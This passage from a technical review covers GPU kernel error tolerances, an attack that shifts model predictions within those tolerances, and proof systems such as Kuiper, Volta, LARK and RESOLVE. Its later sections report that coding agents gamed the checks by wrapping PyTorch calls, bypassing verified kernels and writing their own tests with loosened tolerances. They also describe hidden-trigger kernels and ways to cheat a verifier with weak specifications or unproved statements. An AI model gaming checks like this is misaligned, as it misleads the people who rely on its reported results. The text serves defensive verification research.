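The other way uses measured errors. Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of NVIDIA GPU and compared the GPUs' outputs pair by pair. For every operation, they recorded the whole distribution of differences, kept the highest value at each percentile, and multiplied it by 3. For the two language models, BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits. TAO works in FP32, so this fits with numoracle's weaker performance in that format, where it caught only 43% of faulty Liger runs.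 In BF16, the final rounding makes up most of the error, and a computed limit can be much closer to the errors kernels actually make.

In the attack, a dishonest provider alters the outputs of operations throughout the model to change its prediction to a chosen target. The provider knows every limit, uses gradients to find the most effective changes, and trims each change until it fits. The ranges below cover five groups of targets, from easy to hard:

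| Limit | BERT-large | ResNet-152 (images) | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 15–59% succeeded | 0% | 6–13% |
| Probabilistic | 0% | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
| Measured | 0% | 0% | 0% |

So an adversary can sometimes change a prediction while staying within the limits that rounding analysis allows, and measured limits offer better protection. The measured limits also raised no false alarms on 1,000 honest runs, but the inputs for those runs came from the same datasets as the calibration. Tolerances calibrated in a similar way rejected many correct kernels when Shi changed the inputs. Because the profiles compare the four GPUs only with one another, they can't reveal an error that all four share.

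The 0% for Qwen3-8B is less reassuring than it looks, because the attack aimed at randomly chosen tokens, which typically started about 18 points or more behind the model's choice in raw score. Under the measured limits, the attack closed the gap by about 0.8 points on average. That changes the relative odds of two tokens by a factor of 2.2, which could be enough to promote a close runner-up. However, the attack used the whole model to compute new changes for every input, which a single malicious kernel could not do.

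Each of these attacks targeted a single prediction by a trained model. A kernel used in training could introduce a much smaller error in the same direction at every step. Neither Yao and colleagues nor Shi tested whether such errors would change what the model learns.

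## Kernels with machine-checked proofs, and what the proofs say about rounding

Computed limits make the comparison stricter, but the tester still has to choose the inputs. A proof of correctness covers every input. Its author writes a specification, which is a mathematical statement of what the kernel should compute, and a proof that the code satisfies it. A program called a verifier checks every step of the proof.

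A proof can also rule out faults that may never show up when the kernel runs. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a matrix kernel of about 300 lines that lacks one barrier, so a thread can overwrite data that another thread is still reading. On a given chip the reads may always finish in time, in which case the kernel passes every test, but NVIDIA does not guarantee that order. LARK, a system in which language models write proofs about existing kernels, found where the barrier was missing. It also verified nine of ten kernels from popular open-source software for running language models, and found a new race in the tenth.

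Reads outside an array can be just as hard to notice. While verifying a machine-written convolution in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026) found 64 threads reading from an array of 48 elements. The kernel never used the extra values, and the code ran without an error on three generations of NVIDIA chips, but it might fail on a later one.

Systems differ in what they cover. LARK assumes unlimited memory, so it can't rule out reads and writes beyond the end of an array. Volta, Driscoll and colleagues' checker, can rule them out, but each of its results holds for one set of tensor sizes. A single proof in Kuiper, a programming language for verified kernels, can cover all sizes, memory layouts and number formats.

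### Verified solutions to 100 tasks

*Kuiper* (Martínez, Köpcke and colleagues, 2026) is a language built around permissions. In a simple matrix product, every thread may read both inputs, but only one thread may write each cell of the output, so no two threads can race to write the same cell. The specification requires each cell to end up holding the correct inner product. Once the verifier accepts the program, Kuiper translates it into CUDA.

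Martínez and Sorensen used Kuiper to produce verified solutions to all 100 Level 1 tasks in KernelBench. Anthropic's Claude models wrote almost all of the code, while a human planned and reviewed the work. The models first made each kernel pass KernelBench's test, which is much quicker than a proof, and then used the verifier's error messages to complete the specification and proof.

For 14 tasks, such as ReLU and taking a maximum, the specification guarantees exact floating-point equality. The other 86, including all matrix products, softmax and normalizations, guarantee only an idealized approximation. (A table in the same paper marks 22 tasks as exact. They include tanh, which GPUs can only approximate, so "exact" there presumably means equal to a particular sequence of floating-point operations.)

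### An approximation with no error bound

Kuiper's specifications use the relation x ≈ r, which means that the floating-point number x stands for the real number r. It holds for constants such as 0 ≈ 0 and 1 ≈ 1, and arithmetic preserves it. If x ≈ r and y ≈ s, then

x ⊕ y ≈ r + s and x ⊗ y ≈ r · s

where ⊕ and ⊗ are floating-point addition and multiplication. With these rules, a proof can show that two kernels approximate the same real sum even if they add the terms in different orders.

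The rules contain no term for rounding error, so they put no limit on it. In FP32, (10^8 + 1) − 10^8 gives 0, but under the rules the result approximates 1, so 0 ≈ 1. Multiplying both sides by any number x then gives 0 ≈ x. Martínez and colleagues acknowledge that the system would remain sound if every floating-point number approximated every real number.

A kernel that writes zeros everywhere still can't pass, because the details of floating-point arithmetic aren't available to proofs in Kuiper, so a proof can't rely on a particular sum rounding to 0. It must treat each floating-point number as having a hidden exact value, follow those values through the kernel's operations, and show that the output's hidden value is correct. This means the kernel would return the correct answer if it never rounded. A wrong index or a forgotten term would make the proof fail.

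A kernel can satisfy the specification and still be inaccurate. The textbook matrix-vector kernel that KernelBench rejected satisfies the same specification as the version with Kahan's compensated summation, because the correction that Kahan's method adds is always zero in exact arithmetic. Martínez and Sorensen see this as an advantage because the verdict no longer depends on which inputs a test uses. They also concede that the relation isn't suited to proving error bounds.

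### Comparing kernels as formulas

Volta needs no specification or handwritten proof. It runs a reference kernel and an optimized one on symbols instead of numbers and produces a formula for each output element. It also records which threads read and write each memory location between barriers to detect races. Driscoll and colleagues prove that if Volta finds no race or deadlock, running the threads in any other order gives the same formulas.

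For the softmax of two numbers a and b, a simple kernel and one that subtracts the larger number m, as FlashAttention does, give

e^a / (e^a + e^b) and e^(a−m) / (e^(a−m) + e^(b−m))

Volta rewrites both in a standard form and checks whether their difference is zero for all real inputs. Z3, a widely used general-purpose solver, could not decide the corresponding formulas for FlashAttention.

Volta works for kernels whose tensor sizes and number of threads are known in advance, and whose branches and memory addresses don't depend on the data. This covers many machine-learning kernels, but not sorting or the top-k selection that mixture-of-experts models use to choose experts. Volta also doesn't support square roots, so it can't handle RMSNorm, and it doesn't support the asynchronous copies in many of the fastest recent kernels. It compares only the first block of threads in each kernel and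 assumes that the other blocks behave the same way.

Within these limits, Volta proved equivalence for optimized matrix products, a convolution written by a language model, and forward attention kernels that use the techniques of FlashAttention and FlashAttention-2. Checking the formulas took less than three minutes in every case. Volta also rejected three of the seven summation kernels in a well-known NVIDIA tutorial. Those three assume that neighbouring threads execute in lockstep, which NVIDIA no longer guarantees.

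### Replacing an FP32 accumulator with FP16

Suppose a kernel adds up 4,096 products, each equal to 1. It returns 4,096 with an FP32 accumulator, but with an FP16 accumulator the total stops growing at 2,048, like the sum of random numbers described earlier. Over the real numbers, however, both versions compute the same sum.

The FP16 version satisfies Kuiper's specification. The accumulator in Kuiper's textbook matrix kernel has the same number format as the matrices, so using the verified kernel on FP16 matrices gives an FP16 accumulator without a new proof. Volta also accepts the FP16 version because it treats a conversion between floating-point formats as leaving the number unchanged. In LARK, each register holds an exact real number labelled with a format, so a conversion to FP16 presumably changes only the label. LARK's developers explicitly leave floating-point behavior to tests.

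*RESOLVE* (Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) combines proofs with bit-for-bit tests. A language model rewrites the candidate and the reference as simpler programs with little parallelism, then translates both into Kuiper. Each rewritten version must return the same bits as the one before it on every test input. Finally, the model proves that both Kuiper programs satisfy the same real-number specification.

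The FP16 accumulator would also pass here. The bitwise tests compare the candidate only with simplified versions of itself, which would round the same way, and no step measures how far the candidate's output is from the reference's.

Verification over the real numbers can also reject an accurate kernel. RESOLVE could not verify a sigmoid kernel that replaced the exponential with a Taylor polynomial, though its developers say the kernel may be fine. They point out that the degree-10 and degree-11 Taylor polynomials for e^x count as different functions. At x = 1 they differ by 1/11!, or about 0.000000025, which is less than the error a single FP32 rounding can cause in a number near e.

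A real-number proof of the backward pass could also succeed for the attention kernels whose gradients ruined training, because in exact arithmetic FlashAttention's shortcut for δ is correct and every row of the score gradient adds up to zero.

This kind of proof therefore works best alongside a numerical test. All 100 Kuiper solutions also passed KernelBench's check at a tolerance of 0.0001, though that check has the weaknesses described earlier.

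### Hidden triggers and cheating agents

Martínez and Sorensen argue that no amount of testing can protect against a kernel that a person or model wrote to deceive. Such a kernel could compute softmax correctly until its input contains particular values, and then run different code. If the trigger is two specific numbers in fixed positions, each with 24 random bits, a random test would set it off about once in 280 trillion attempts. A proof covers every input, including the trigger, so the kernel would fail verification if the hidden code computed anything other than softmax.

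A kernel that multiplied every output by 1.01 would also fail the proof, although PyTorch's default BF16 tolerance accepts that error. But if the trigger only switched the kernel to a coarser accumulator, both branches would compute the same sum in real arithmetic, and the kernel would still meet the specification. Volta would reject that kernel because it branches on its data, but would accept one that always used the coarser accumulator.

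They also argue that any gap between the test and the intended computation leaves a model room for reward hacking, and that patching known exploits hasn't stopped new ones. Early on, some of their own agents submitted wrappers that simply called PyTorch, some bypassed the verified kernel with handwritten CUDA, and some wrote their own tests with tolerances adjusted to pass. Martínez and Sorensen had to ban these tricks in writing and require KernelBench's original test.

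### What a proof leaves to trust

An agent can cheat a verifier by writing a weak specification, such as one that guarantees only memory safety. It can also use a command such as *admit*, which accepts a statement without proof. Martínez and Sorensen searched the code for these commands and had a human review each solution. They argue that specifications are easier to review than kernels because specifications are short and many kernels can share them. Their collection still relies on a few unproved statements about which parts of a program can access which memory.

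Users also have to trust the verifier, the translation into CUDA, NVIDIA's compiler and the model of the GPU. CUDA has no official formal definition, so Martínez and colleagues based their model on its documentation and earlier research. The model leaves out the rule that all threads in a group must take part in a tensor-core operation, and Kuiper doesn't prove that a kernel ever finishes. Martínez and Sorensen argue that these tools are the same for every kernel and many people examine them, whereas users have to trust a separate tolerance and reference for each benchmark.

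Proving kernels correct takes considerable effort, although much of the work can be reused. Most of the work on the 100 tasks went into shared components, and a typical task then needed 60 to 150 lines. Few of the resulting kernels are as fast as they could be. In RESOLVE, 11 of the 14 KernelBench kernels that went through the whole process passed. The median kernel took 2 hours 23 minutes and used 5.7 million tokens, mostly for the specification and proof.

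### Proofs that include rounding

*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) describes a system that works with actual FP32 values instead of real numbers. It translates both the PyTorch program and the CUDA kernel into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. An automatic solver or a language model then tries to prove that the two return equal values. Browne, Lee and Salvi tried this on 30 KernelBench problems. A separate tool checks the kernel for races and memory errors.

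An FP16 accumulator would change the values, so the proof should fail. But a different order of addition changes them too, so this approach presumably also excludes many of the rewrites that make kernels fast. Chips also differ in how they round functions such as the exponential, so Browne and colleagues treat each one as an unknown function that both programs share. The result then applies to real hardware only if PyTorch and the kernel compute that function identically, which they may not do if the reference runs on a CPU.

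To prove an error bound instead of equality, Kuiper's rule for addition would have to keep track of error. If x is within a of r, and y is within b of s, then the computed sum is within

a + b + u(|r + s| + a + b)

of r + s, where u is the unit roundoff of the accumulator's format. For the sum of 4,096 ones, the worst-case limit for an FP32 accumulator is about 1. The FP16 version is off by 2,048, so it would violate a specification that included this limit.

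Driscoll and colleagues doubt that worst-case bounds are useful, because reordering a long sum can cause huge errors on contrived inputs. A bound that depends on the input, like the limits Shi computes, would partly avoid this problem. A proof could state such a bound as a formula that holds for all inputs.

A proof that bounds a GPU kernel's rounding error for all inputs would also need an exact model of tensor-core arithmetic, which NVIDIA doesn't document. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites open-source models that reproduce every matrix instruction on ten GPU architectures bit for bit. No published system appears to have combined such models with a proof of this kind. The developers of RESOLVE, like Martínez and Sorensen, leave error bounds to future work.
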